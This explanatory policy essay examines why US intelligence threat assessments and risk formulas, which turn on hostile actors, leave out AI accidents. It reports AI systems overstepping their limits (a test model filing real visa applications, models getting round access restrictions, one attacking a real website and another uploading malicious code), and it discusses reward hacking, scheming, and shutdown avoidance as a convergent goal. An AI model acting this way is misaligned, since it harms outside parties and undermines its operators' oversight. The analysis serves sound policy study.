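# How government threat assessments built around hostile actors leave out AI accidents

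## What threat assessments and AI accidents are

A threat assessment is an official judgement of which actors or dangers may harm a country, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Governments produce these assessments regularly, usually because a law, order or directive (a mandate) requires it. The people who write them mostly work in intelligence and security agencies, where much of the work is studying who opponents are, what they want and what they can do. Artificial intelligence fits easily into this work as something an opponent might use or steal, but harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it is harder to fit in.

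A small case from 2026 shows the difficulty. The AI company Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the model then found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that it filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. Nobody had told the model to apply for a visa. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems.

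An AI accident has no obvious place in government reports. Cybersecurity reports cover break-ins, and an AI accident can happen without one. Fraud investigators look for a culprit. A national threat assessment ordinarily starts from someone who wishes the United States harm.

In the United States, threat assessments are written by the intelligence community, the agencies that gather and analyse information on foreign powers, armed groups and other dangers. It includes the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the intelligence branches of the armed services and several civilian departments. The Director of National Intelligence heads it. The president and his advisers use its assessments to set priorities, and members of Congress use them when they approve funding and question officials. State officials, companies and reporters also read the unclassified version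 of the main yearly assessment. A danger that appears in that assessment tends to attract analysts, funding and questions at hearings. A danger left out may still be the responsibility of another part of government, such as a safety regulator, but it has to compete for attention without the benefit of being listed.

The intelligence leadership heard about the visa applications. In October 2026, Jay Clayton was both Director of National Intelligence and the administration's "AI czar". Curi and colleagues report that he and officials of the White House's Super Intelligence Force told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected agencies and the public. This does not show whether his office's assessments can cover such an event.

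The task force's name follows the wording of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Existing legal definitions stay the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human, but the term doesn't have that meaning in a federal document of late 2026, so an "SI incident" may involve an ordinary model.

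### Threats, hazards and risks

In security analysis, a threat is a possible harm from an actor that has both the intent and the capability to cause it. A burglar who wants to rob a house and knows how to force the back door is a threat to the household. A boy who wants to get in but cannot reach the latch lacks the capability, so he is not currently a threat. A hazard is a source of harm that needs no intent, such as ice on the front step. A vulnerability is a weakness that exposes the household to a threat or hazard, such as a weak lock or a missing handrail. The consequence is the resulting harm, such as stolen silver or a broken hip. Risk combines the consequence with its likelihood, so a household where burglary is rare and ice is common may reasonably spend more on salt than on locks.

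The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses the word "threat" in two senses in its lexicon of risk terms. In the entry for "adversary", DHS (2010) explains that an adversary may intend to do harm without being able to, whereas a threat has both the intent and the capability. The department's formal definition of a threat, which the federal emergency agency FEMA reprints, is broader and covers any "natural or manmade occurrence, individual, entity, or action" with the potential to do harm. That includes a hurricane, and also an AI model that files visa forms without being told to. A DHS office therefore could not cite this definition as a reason to leave AI accidents out of a threat assessment. The lexicon is specific to DHS, however, so an intelligence analyst elsewhere can use the narrower sense without breaking any rule in it.

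The same lexicon defines an "accidental hazard" as a source of harm that arises from "negligence, error, or unintended failure". The department's example is a chemical storage tank in a loading area with no concrete barrier around it. An AI agent (a system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running software or filling in web forms) is a similar hazard when it has a live internet connection that its task does not require.

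Another of the department's terms, "adaptive risk", fits AI less well. DHS uses it where people cause harm intentionally, because people, unlike ice, can change their behaviour when they meet a defence. But Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which a model worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee, which nobody at the company had intended. An AI agent can therefore look for a way past a defence as an adversary would, even when, like a natural hazard, it has no hostile purpose. The lexicon dates from 2010, when there was little reason to provide for this combination.

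Some official assessments cover both threats and hazards. These all-hazards assessments rank attacks, accidents and natural events together by likelihood and impact. The definition in the Department of Energy's *All-Hazard Risk Assessment* lists accidents and "technological events" alongside natural disasters, space weather, terrorism and acts of war. The visa applications would belong on that list, even if they ranked low.

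### Attacks, misuse and accidents

People use "AI incident" to mean at least three things. In an attack on an AI system, somebody tampers with the system or steals it. The attacker may poison the data a model learns from, or plant text on a web page that the model will read and treat as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. In misuse, the system works as designed and a person deliberately uses it to do harm, for example to get help with a biological weapon. An AI accident is harm, or a serious breach of limits, that an AI system causes without its operator or an attacker directing it to. An analyst can assess intent and capability for attacks and misuse because a person is behind both, but in an accident there is no obvious person whose intent the analyst could assess.

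Federal officials at first grouped deliberate misuse of AI with accidents. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed two categories. The first covers attacks on AI systems. The second covers harm that results from an AI system's use or failure, with "misuse or malfunction" under one heading. A foreign state that runs hacking operations through a commercial model therefore falls into the same category as a chatbot that invents facts. This may suit an emergency responder, who has to contain the damage whatever the motive, but it suits a threat analyst badly, because motive is among the first things an analyst has to establish.

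Five months later, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), introduced the term "SI control incident". It covers significant uninstructed actions by one or more agents that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or secure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to act. If a planted prompt steered the agent, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

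The agencies treat a control incident as one that the AI system causes, and a cybersecurity incident as one that targets a system or information. An event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. For events that are only control incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA give the examples of an agent that, without authority, moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments.

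Control incidents and AI accidents overlap only partly. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose has caused harm but has probably not evaded any control. An agent that escapes its test environment and does nothing further can count as a control incident even if it harms nobody.

Accidents themselves come in several kinds, and three of them matter most for national assessments.

The visa case shows autonomous behaviour outside the task. The agent has a legitimate job, meets an obstacle and takes a step that its operator never authorised. Persistence and access to real systems are enough for this to happen, even without a malicious goal.

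Reward hacking works differently. Developers can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they train it, or direct it on the job, with a measure that stands in for the aim. Suppose a company judges a customer-service agent by the number of complaints it closes. Marking a complaint closed without an answer adds as much to the count as solving it, and takes far less effort. Unless the company checks on the customers, the agent does better by closing complaints unanswered, and its score can be highest when the service is worst. Raunak and Cihon list reward hacking as a malfunction, although in a sense the agent did exactly what the measure rewarded. The word "uninstructed" is also ambiguous here, because the company asked for closed complaints but not for this way of closing them. The case would fall under the agencies' definition only because that definition covers implicit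 as well as explicit policies, and only if the actions were significant.

In a cascading failure, a fault in one system causes faults in others that depend on it. For example, an AI purchasing agent might misread a stock figure. An ordinary scheduling program then relies on that figure and halts a production line, and a second AI agent responds to the halt by cancelling deliveries to a hospital. Only the first agent has made an error; the other two systems have worked correctly. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend that operators look for such chains across both AI and non-AI systems. They also distinguish misalignment, roughly an AI system's pursuit of aims that its makers did not intend, from what they call "pure malfunctions". Either can start a cascade, but they argue that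 pure malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem.

These kinds of accident overlap in practice. For example, an agent may depart from its task to raise its score, and its actions may then set off a chain of events that leads to an accident.

### How bad an accident has to be

The most serious accidents end in loss of control, meaning that operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. The literature has no agreed definition of the term. Stix and colleagues found that the International AI Safety Report reserves it for cases with no clear path back to control, while the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a much lower threshold. A system can meet the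 bill's definition just by operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, so on a literal reading 20 stray visa applications would qualify.

The Apollo study sorts events by severity and persistence, meaning how hard they are to stop. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction or something equally final. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Deviation" ranks below both. It causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of the economic threshold that US agencies use to identify national-level events in their Strategic National Risk Assessment.

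The visa applications are a deviation at most, and a national threat assessment might leave them out simply because they were too small. It probably wouldn't have mentioned a lone hacker who sent in 20 bogus forms either. Testing whether an assessment neglects accidents therefore requires comparing them with attacks of similar size. It would be evidence of neglect if an assessment left out an accident, or a plausible prospect of one, that it would have covered if a foreign government had been responsible.

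### When an accident looks like an attack

That comparison requires someone to tell the two apart, which is often impossible at the moment of discovery because the victim sees the action but not its cause. A State Department clerk with a batch of incomplete applications would reasonably suspect a prankster, a fraudster or a foreign service testing the system. Even after Anthropic had explained what happened, the White House task force referred to the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" in a statement that Curi and colleagues printed in full. Fraud normally implies an intention to deceive, but the statement did not identify anyone who had that intention.

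More serious cases are harder to classify. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that, during security tests, Anthropic's models mistakenly treated their environment as a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. To the company's defenders, this was a cyberattack in every technical respect, and only the developer's transcripts could reveal the mistake behind it. The case also doesn't fit neatly into the definition of an accident, because the tests did call for attacks, though on imaginary targets.

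It is just as easy to mistake an attack for an accident. Hoefer observes that a jailbreak, where a person talks a model out of its restrictions, can produce headlines similar to those about an agent that breaches a limit on its own. An operator might report a baffling malfunction when an outsider had planted the instruction. The developer or the operator holds the evidence needed to tell the two apart (the prompts, the agent's record of its steps and the settings of the test), and an intelligence agency that watches foreign adversaries doesn't routinely see it.

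### Three forms of the claim

Published threat assessments may in fact discuss AI accidents. If they leave them out, they could do so in three ways, each of which calls for different proof and a different remedy.

The law may limit a threat assessment to hostile actors. A chapter on AI accidents would then exceed the assessment's mandate, and could be included only if the wording of that mandate changed.

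Alternatively, the law requiring an assessment may not define "threats." The people writing the assessment must then choose between the two senses in the DHS lexicon. They could include accidents without a change in the law, but they aren't required to.

In the third form, the law allows agencies to cover AI accidents, but in practice they leave them out. The mandate is broad enough to include a failure with no attacker, and may even name technological dangers in general, but the agencies still write about adversaries because their training, sources and division of labour lead them to. Showing this requires comparing what the mandate permits with what the agencies have published over several years. This form would be the easiest of the three to remedy, since the Director of National Intelligence could order the change without waiting for Congress.

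## What the mandates ask for and what the assessments say

Whether an AI accident can appear in an official assessment depends first on the wording of the mandate. Four questions sort most mandates:

- What subject does the mandate name?
- Does it require an actor, meaning a person, group or state that causes the harm or wants to?
- What counts as an incident?
- What recommendations must the authors make?

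Clauses in the same mandate can require different things, so the title alone is a poor guide. Whether a clause sets a limit or a minimum also matters. When a law lists what a report "shall include", the agency can usually add more, so the report may still cover accidents that the law doesn't mention.

### A bill about terrorists who use AI

H.R. 1736, the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would require the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, to assess how terrorists use generative AI. This scope leaves almost no room for assessing accidents. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, with further reports due annually for five years.

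The bill is not law. The House Homeland Security Committee approved it 21–0, and the House passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2025, according to The Lobby News' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*. The Senate sent it to committee the next day, and LegiScan's *US HB1736* still listed it there in September 2026. Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a companion bill in June 2026, S. 4762, also called the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). LegiScan's *US SB4762* shows no action since that bill's referral to the same committee. Both bills lapse if Congress passes neither before its term ends in early January 2027.

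The bill leaves out accidents because it requires each report to assess threats from "the use of generative artificial intelligence for terrorism". The original title referred to "terrorist organizations", and the House broadened it to cover use for terrorism by anyone, but such use is still deliberate. The bill uses the definition of terrorism in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which requires an apparent intention to intimidate or coerce a population or to influence a government. An AI agent that shut down a hospital's computers by mistake could do as much damage as a bomber, but DHS would have no reason to mention it in this report.

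The definition of generative AI also excludes some accidents. It covers models that generate "derived synthetic content", such as text, images and video, so it probably leaves out software that balances the load on a power grid. It probably includes agents built on language models, because their commands and form entries are text.

The clause on incidents is narrower still. DHS must analyse the previous year's cases of a "foreign terrorist organization or individual" using or trying to use generative AI to spread extremist messages and help recruit people to violence, or to get better at developing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Failed attempts count, so DHS would have to analyse a case in which an ISIS member asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent and gets a useless answer. If a laboratory's AI system proposes an equally deadly compound while searching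 for medicines, that is not an incident under the bill, because nobody was trying to make a weapon.

A chatbot could also keep a lonely teenager talking by agreeing with his violent fantasies until he acted on them. The harm would be close to the radicalisation the bill describes, but no group or individual would have used the chatbot to radicalise him.

The list also omits some attacks, such as terrorists using AI to break into computer networks. DHS could still discuss these, because the list is a minimum and the general duty covers any terrorist use of generative AI. Accidents fall outside both the list and the general duty.

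The recommendations must counter threats posed by "such terrorist organization or individual". DHS might propose sanctions, faster removal of propaganda or better screening of what people ask chatbots. Screening could also prevent a few accidents. A stronger barrier between test systems and the live internet might have prevented the visa applications, but it would not counter any threat the bill covers.

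The information-sharing clause would not help an official who wanted to include an accident anyway. It directs the FBI, the intelligence community and other relevant agencies to give DHS their information on terrorism threats that involve generative AI. DHS must also review what fusion centers have gathered on these threats and send the relevant information back to the centers. (Fusion centers are offices where federal, state and local agencies pool information about crime and terrorism.) If a fusion center heard about a malfunctioning AI agent at a local water company, this bill would not require it to tell DHS. The accident would be missing from the material DHS works from, regardless of the general rules on what agencies may collect.

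The sponsors meant the bill to address deliberate threats. In the House debate (Congressional Record, 2025), its author, August Pfluger, spoke of "hostile actors" and of outmanoeuvring anyone "seeking to do us harm". Representative Goldman of New York mentioned biased algorithms, which can do harm without an enemy, but only as background to his remarks on terrorists. Announcing the companion bill in *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2026), Scott said that the country has "enemies in all corners of the world". A counterterrorism bill can reasonably confine itself to terrorists, so the exclusion is a problem only if no other mandate covers what this one leaves out.

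### A bill that names loss of control

Another bill before the same Congress covers accidents explicitly. S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), is the Hawley–Blumenthal bill with the very broad definition of loss of control. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems, initially those whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Those that failed to comply would be fined at least $1 million a day.

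The subject here is the AI system, whoever is using it. The bill's term is "adverse AI incident", which covers:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- scheming, which means that a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist group or another enemy of the government will weaponise the system;
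- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

An attempt at any of these also counts. Only the item on weaponisation requires an adversary, so the list covers the main kinds of accident. The visa applications would qualify as loss of control. A system that games its reward arguably pursues goals "different from those intended". A cascading failure that reaches a power station threatens critical infrastructure.

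The programme would also have to collect data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents" for each system tested, which threat assessments lack. Its recommendations, which include containment protocols, contingency plans, certification and licensing, are also relevant to accidents. The department would have to consider options as drastic as nationalisation. The Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year.

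However, the definition is so broad that a single figure for likelihood would be almost useless. A system that behaves contrary to its instructions meets the definition of loss of control even if it does no harm. Suppose a model disobeys an instruction in one task out of every thousand, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one incident in 5,000 tasks is then 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or more than 99 per cent. Nearly every model would have a likelihood close to 100 per cent, including models whose only failure was ignoring a word limit. A useful assessment would need separate rates for trivial, serious and disastrous failures, but the bill does not require the department to report them.

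S. 2938 has other gaps. Its tests would estimate what a system might do, but no clause requires a company to report what its system has already done. Smaller models fall below the computing threshold. The Department of Energy would send the test results to Congress, but intelligence analysts would not be required to use them. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026.

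### The law behind the annual assessment

The main yearly assessment has a much shorter mandate, section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to give Congress an assessment of "worldwide threats to the national security of the United States" by the first Monday of each February, and it doesn't specify the content any further.

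The section does not name an adversary or require recommendations, and the only term it defines is "appropriate congressional committees". An AI accident could therefore be excluded only because of its scale, or because the word "threats" implies an adversary.

The neighbouring provision, which Congress enacted in 2014, offers some evidence of what "threat" means. It requires the intelligence strategy to assess threats to the intelligence community, "including threats from foreign intelligence and security services and insider threats", and separately to identify sources of "technological risk". Someone who favours the narrow reading could argue that Congress uses "threat" for people and "risk" for things that go wrong. But "including" introduces examples, not a complete definition, and although Congress named particular actors in 2014, it named none when it wrote section 617 six years later.

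The broad reading seems stronger, mainly because the agencies already follow it. Their assessment under section 617 covers infectious disease, which can cause harm without a hostile actor. Congress has also asked intelligence officials about safety before. OpenJurist's *50 USC 404i* reproduces a provision that ordered a yearly intelligence report on the "safety and security" of Russia's nuclear facilities, where poor maintenance would be a hazard even if Russia were not an adversary.

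Section 617 also requires the report to be unclassified, with a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods. Such an annex might discuss AI accidents, so their absence from the public text doesn't prove that the agencies have ignored them. But a general judgement on how likely AI systems are to fail would seldom reveal a source, so under the law it belongs in the public part.

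### What the March 2026 assessment contains

The *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2026 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) is just over 30 pages long. Its table of contents starts with a section on the homeland, covering drugs, other crime, migration, terrorism, missiles and the Arctic. Next comes "Technological Challenges", with one entry on AI and another on quantum computing. The rest covers military, space, cyber and weapons-of-mass-destruction threats, and then the regions of the world. AI accidents would have fit under the existing AI heading.

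The foreword, however, describes the role of intelligence as providing "early warnings and indicators of changes to adversary intent and capabilities". This is the narrow sense of a threat, and it comes from the agencies, since section 617 contains nothing like it. An analyst who followed this description would look for changes in what China or Iran wants and can do, but not for changes in how often commercial AI agents exceed their instructions.

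The AI entry takes up about a page. Most of it concerns competition: the advantage of leading in AI, the importance of advanced chips, and China's aim to displace the United States as leader by 2030. The agencies also describe AI's use in targeting, weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis.

The agencies mention failure briefly. They call it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and add that military and intelligence uses carry risks that need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. They were evidently aware that an AI system might act outside human control, and they write in the introduction to the technology part that such new risks "require serious analysis". But the AI entry gives no likelihood of a serious failure and doesn't discuss which systems are most prone to one, what damage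 it might do or what signs would precede it.

The agencies make specific estimates and judgments on other subjects. They put al-Qa'ida's membership at between 15,000 and 28,000. They project that the number of missiles that threaten the homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they judge that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. These estimates could be wrong, but readers can plan around them now and check them later. Readers cannot check the sentence on human control in this way, because it is advice, which section 617 does not ask for, when it should be an assessment.

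The assessments also leave out foreign accidents. The agencies report that China is promoting AI on a large scale at home and abroad, but they don't consider what would happen if a widely used Chinese system failed. The foreign focus of intelligence work doesn't easily explain this omission, since a failure in a Chinese system is a foreign event.

### Accidents, climate and disease in earlier editions

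Ten years earlier, the Director of National Intelligence did list accidents. The Hill's *Intelligence chief warns of threats from AI* quotes James Clapper's prepared remarks for a Senate hearing on the 2016 assessment. The implications of "broader AI deployment" he listed included greater vulnerability to cyberattack, difficulty in attributing responsibility, help for foreign weapons and intelligence systems, "the risk of accidents and related liability issues", and unemployment. The accidents on this list could result from wider use of AI without any adversary.

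The next year's edition of the *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Coats, 2017) kept the same list but presented the items as implications of "our adversaries' abilities to use AI". Accidents now appeared only as a consequence of what adversaries could do with AI. This makes little sense for some of the items, since a lawsuit over a self-driving car or a clerk losing her job to software doesn't depend on an adversary's abilities. Coats gave no reason for the change. Somebody may have fitted an old list to a new opening sentence.

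In his chapter on cyber threats, Coats warned that Americans were handing decisions to "potentially vulnerable automated systems", but the danger he described was that cyberattacks would do more damage. Here too, he did not discuss the possibility that the systems would fail without an attack.

By 2019 the emphasis had moved to rivalry. NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* reprints a passage about a "global race to develop artificial intelligence", and the 2026 pages on chips and Chinese ambitions also focus on rivalry. Even in 2016 and 2017, though, accidents got only part of a sentence and no estimate of likelihood.

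The assessments cover climate change and disease, so the lack of an enemy doesn't by itself explain why they left out AI accidents. OODA Loop's summary of the 2016 edition mentions climate change among the challenges covered. The Future of Life Institute put climate change in the headline of its summary of the 2017 edition, which had a chapter on "Human Security". The intelligence community's web page on the report, *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, still includes environmental and natural resources issues in the report's scope. In 2026 the agencies warn that Ebola and mpox keep appearing in new parts of Africa and "threaten to spill over".

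The older editions are evidence of what intelligence officials were used to writing about, but they predate section 617, so they aren't evidence of how officials interpreted that law. The Ebola passage is better evidence of that, because the agencies wrote it in a report they describe as their response to the law.

### Whether the most direct threats explain the gap

One reasonable defence of the AI pages is that a short report has to put the most direct threats first, and nobody could use it to set priorities if it gave every danger a paragraph. The 2026 assessment states that it focuses on "the most direct, serious threats", primarily during the next year. beSpacific's *Annual Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* quotes nearly the same sentence from the April 2021 edition, so this focus was not invented to excuse the treatment of AI. The 2026 foreword also warns against thinking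 that every problem in the world threatens the United States directly.

The timing also supports the defence, because the authors used information available up to 14 March 2026 and Anthropic's model didn't file its first stray visa application until May.

But the report contains a fair amount that is indirect or remote, which suggests that directness and urgency did not decide what went in. The agencies devote most of a page to quantum computing, including a code-breaking machine that no country has built and whose timing they call unclear. They note that extreme weather will "indirectly drive migration", discuss the strain that retiring workers will put on pensions in Italy and Germany, and count Russia's 42 Arctic icebreakers. They do not include a sentence on the likelihood of AI failures, though it would have taken no more room than the icebreaker count.

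Each of these entries touches a subject the agencies already follow. They care about bad weather because it may send migrants north, about European pensions because they compete with allied defence budgets, and about quantum computers because one would let a rival read American secrets.

The closest parallel to an AI accident is in the pages on weapons of mass destruction, where the agencies write that advances in biotechnology could raise the potential for "biological safety events resulting in the unintentional release of pathogens". This is an accident with a new technology and no attacker, which the AI entry lacks. But it comes at the end of a bullet point about state weapons programmes, and it too has no estimate of likelihood. The agencies will apparently mention an accident if it is closely related to an adversary's activities.

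The remaining defence is size, which is a fair reason to leave out small accidents that have already happened. The smallest attacks in the report give a rough idea of how big an event has to be to be included. One is a cyberattack on a US medical technology company, in which a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems. The visa applications case was far smaller.

The agencies had little reason to leave out the prospect of a large AI accident. They assess a quantum computer entirely on what it might do in the future, and their introduction says that attention now may help "head off greater threats in the future". It would have been acceptable to judge serious AI failures unlikely in the coming year, because that would have shown Congress that the agencies had considered the risk.

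The next edition is due on 1 February 2027. It will be the first since the AI failures of 2026, so the agencies won't be able to explain a similar gap by pointing to their cutoff date for collecting information.

### A register of natural and malign risks

The missing estimate could come from outside the intelligence community. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025), which calls for a National Risk Register. A risk register lists dangers, usually with the likelihood and impact of each. Officials must use the National Risk Register's figures to inform the intelligence community, federal budget priorities, and investment by states and companies. Threat analysts would therefore receive a number for AI accidents if the register included them, but would have one less reason to consider them if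 it left them out.

The order requires the register to quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, related systems and their users. A hurricane is a natural risk and a cyberattack is a malign one. A dam collapse caused by an engineer's mistake is neither, and nor is an AI agent shutting down a city's pumps without being told to. Elsewhere in the order, the White House lists cyberattacks, wildfires, hurricanes and space weather as examples, but no accidents of this kind.

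The order's wording doesn't stop officials from adding accidents. "Natural and malign" may be loose shorthand for everything that can go wrong, and the order's statement of purpose refers more generally to "threats and hazards". But nothing in the wording would prompt an official drawing up a first list to think of accidents, whereas several registers abroad have a separate category for them.

The order also directs officials to "move away from an all-hazards approach" in preparedness policy, and for critical infrastructure it calls for a "risk-informed approach" instead. All-hazards assessments include accidents by definition, so moving away from them means accidents could be left out. Risk-informed assessments can still include accidents, because officials can estimate how likely a machine is to fail, and with what consequences, without considering intent.

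The order required the *National Resilience Strategy* (White House, 2026) within 90 days, but it came out in June 2026, about a year late. Some of its wording could support including AI accidents in the register. Its stated goal is that no "adversary or hazard" should be able to hold the country at risk, and "hazard" can cover more than natural events. The White House also criticizes existing policies for dealing with "isolated emergencies rather than systemic disruption", which could justify close attention to cascading failures.

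Other parts of the strategy are less promising. Under it, officials should base their figures on realistic assessments and avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". An official could cite that phrase to exclude an irreversible loss of control, but could hardly use it to exclude the kinds of failure that companies have already documented. In the strategy, the White House presents AI as something to build quickly and integrate into American systems, and doesn't discuss it as a possible source of disruption.

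Under the order, officials had until 13 November 2025 to coordinate the development of the register. Seven months later, the strategy still described the register's implementation as a future step. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expected the register to concentrate on high-priority risks such as Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking group. Officials can quantify hurricane risk from decades of weather records, and for Volt Typhoon they can at least judge the group's intentions and capabilities. AI accidents have a short record and no motive, so officials would need another way to quantify their risk.

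## Why the threat formula gives an accident no score

Security analysts often break a risk into three factors and multiply them:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

For an attack, the threat is the likelihood that somebody attempts it, the vulnerability is the likelihood that the attempt succeeds, and the consequence is the loss if it does. Many analysts get the first factor from a second formula:

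Threat = Intent × Capability

An AI accident has no attacker, so an analyst who uses both formulas has to enter zero for intent. This makes both the threat and the risk zero, however often the accident happens and however much damage it does.

### One formula for floods and another for enemies

Only the second formula requires a hostile actor. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) suggests that the three-factor product may go back to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. For a flood, the threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, the vulnerability is the chance that the levees fail at that flow, and the consequence is the damage the flooding causes.

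Intent entered the formula during the Cold War. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the second formula to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, who wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Singer was writing about disarmament and how states perceive each other. If either factor is zero, so is the perceived threat. This is sensible for telling enemies from friends. The United States doesn't plan its defences around British nuclear missiles, although they could destroy American cities. But the formula fails when an analyst applies it to something that can cause harm without intent.

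The two formulas now often appear together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute funded, presents both as familiar tools of national security analysis. Such scores can affect funding. For example, FEMA uses a formula built on threat, vulnerability and consequence to help divide terrorism grants among states and cities (Mitch, Saum-Manning and colleagues, *Independent Review of the Homeland Security Grant Program Terrorism Risk Formula*, 2023).

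Official definitions do leave some room for accidents. The DHS lexicon gives two rules for calculating a threat. For an intentional hazard, the analyst estimates how likely an adversary is to attempt an attack, considering intent and capability. For any other hazard, the analyst estimates how likely it is to "manifest", without considering intent. An analyst who followed the second rule would give an AI accident a score.

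One example in the lexicon combines both kinds of danger in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a damaged system to everything that could have damaged it. There is a 5 per cent chance that someone attempts an attack, a 10 per cent chance that the guards fail to stop it, and a 30 per cent chance that the security equipment fails. Multiplying these gives a 0.15 per cent chance of a successful attack. A natural disaster has a 20 per cent chance of doing the same damage, which brings the total to about 20.12 per cent. An analyst who counted only attacks would put the chance of damage more than 100 times too low.

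NIST's guide to assessing computer security risks also treats accidents separately. ICANN's outline of the guide, *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, lists the range of effects as the characteristic to record for an accidental source. A commercial summary, The Art of Service's *Threat Source and Event Identification*, lists software failure as a "structural" source, along with IT equipment failure, and applies capability, intent and targeting only to adversaries. The zero therefore comes from applying a definition of threat meant for attackers to every source, which these official methods don't require.

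### An attack and an accident with the same expected loss

An example shows how much the choice of definition matters. All the numbers in it are invented.

A criminal group is considering an attack on one of 200 hospital chains. An analyst scores its intent at 0.5, meaning an even chance that it decides to attack this year, and its capability at 0.4, meaning a 40 per cent chance that it can launch the attack if it does. The threat is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or one attempt every five years on average. The hospitals' defences fail half the time, and a successful attack costs $100 million.

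The same 200 chains each use an AI agent to maintain their computers. The agent causes a serious failure once in 1,000 deployment-years (one deployment-year is one agent working in one chain for a year), or 0.2 times a year across all 200 chains. The hospitals' backups fail to contain half of these failures, and each uncontained failure costs $100 million.

| | Criminal group | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
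| Events per year | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 |
| Chance that the defences fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss per event | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Score when threat = intent × capability | $10 million | $0 |

An insurer covering all 200 chains would expect to pay out the same amount for each danger. A budget office that relied on the last row would fund defences against the criminals but none against the agents.

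Intelligence analysts rarely do this arithmetic. As DHS notes, they usually express likelihood in ranges, such as "remote" or "even chance". An assessment is more likely to leave an accident out than to score it zero, because an analyst who looks for intent and finds none has no reason to write an entry.

The three obvious ways to repair the formula are to give the AI system a score for intent, to replace intent with a failure rate, and to judge by capability alone.

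### Treating the AI system as an actor

People disagree about whether an AI system can have intent. The Federation of American Scientists describes a "normal technology" view, in which people remain the main source of threat and AI amplifies what they can do. In the "autonomous power" view, sufficiently advanced systems could become threat actors themselves, with goals and strategies outside human control.

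The argument for the second view doesn't depend on malice. Suppose one AI system has to maximise a factory's output and another has to find a cure for a disease. Each will fail if somebody switches it off, so both have a reason to prevent that, although nobody gave them that aim. Researchers call such aims convergent instrumental goals, because systems with very different final goals may arrive at the same intermediate ones. The danger comes from a system that pursues a harmful intermediate goal and escapes control.

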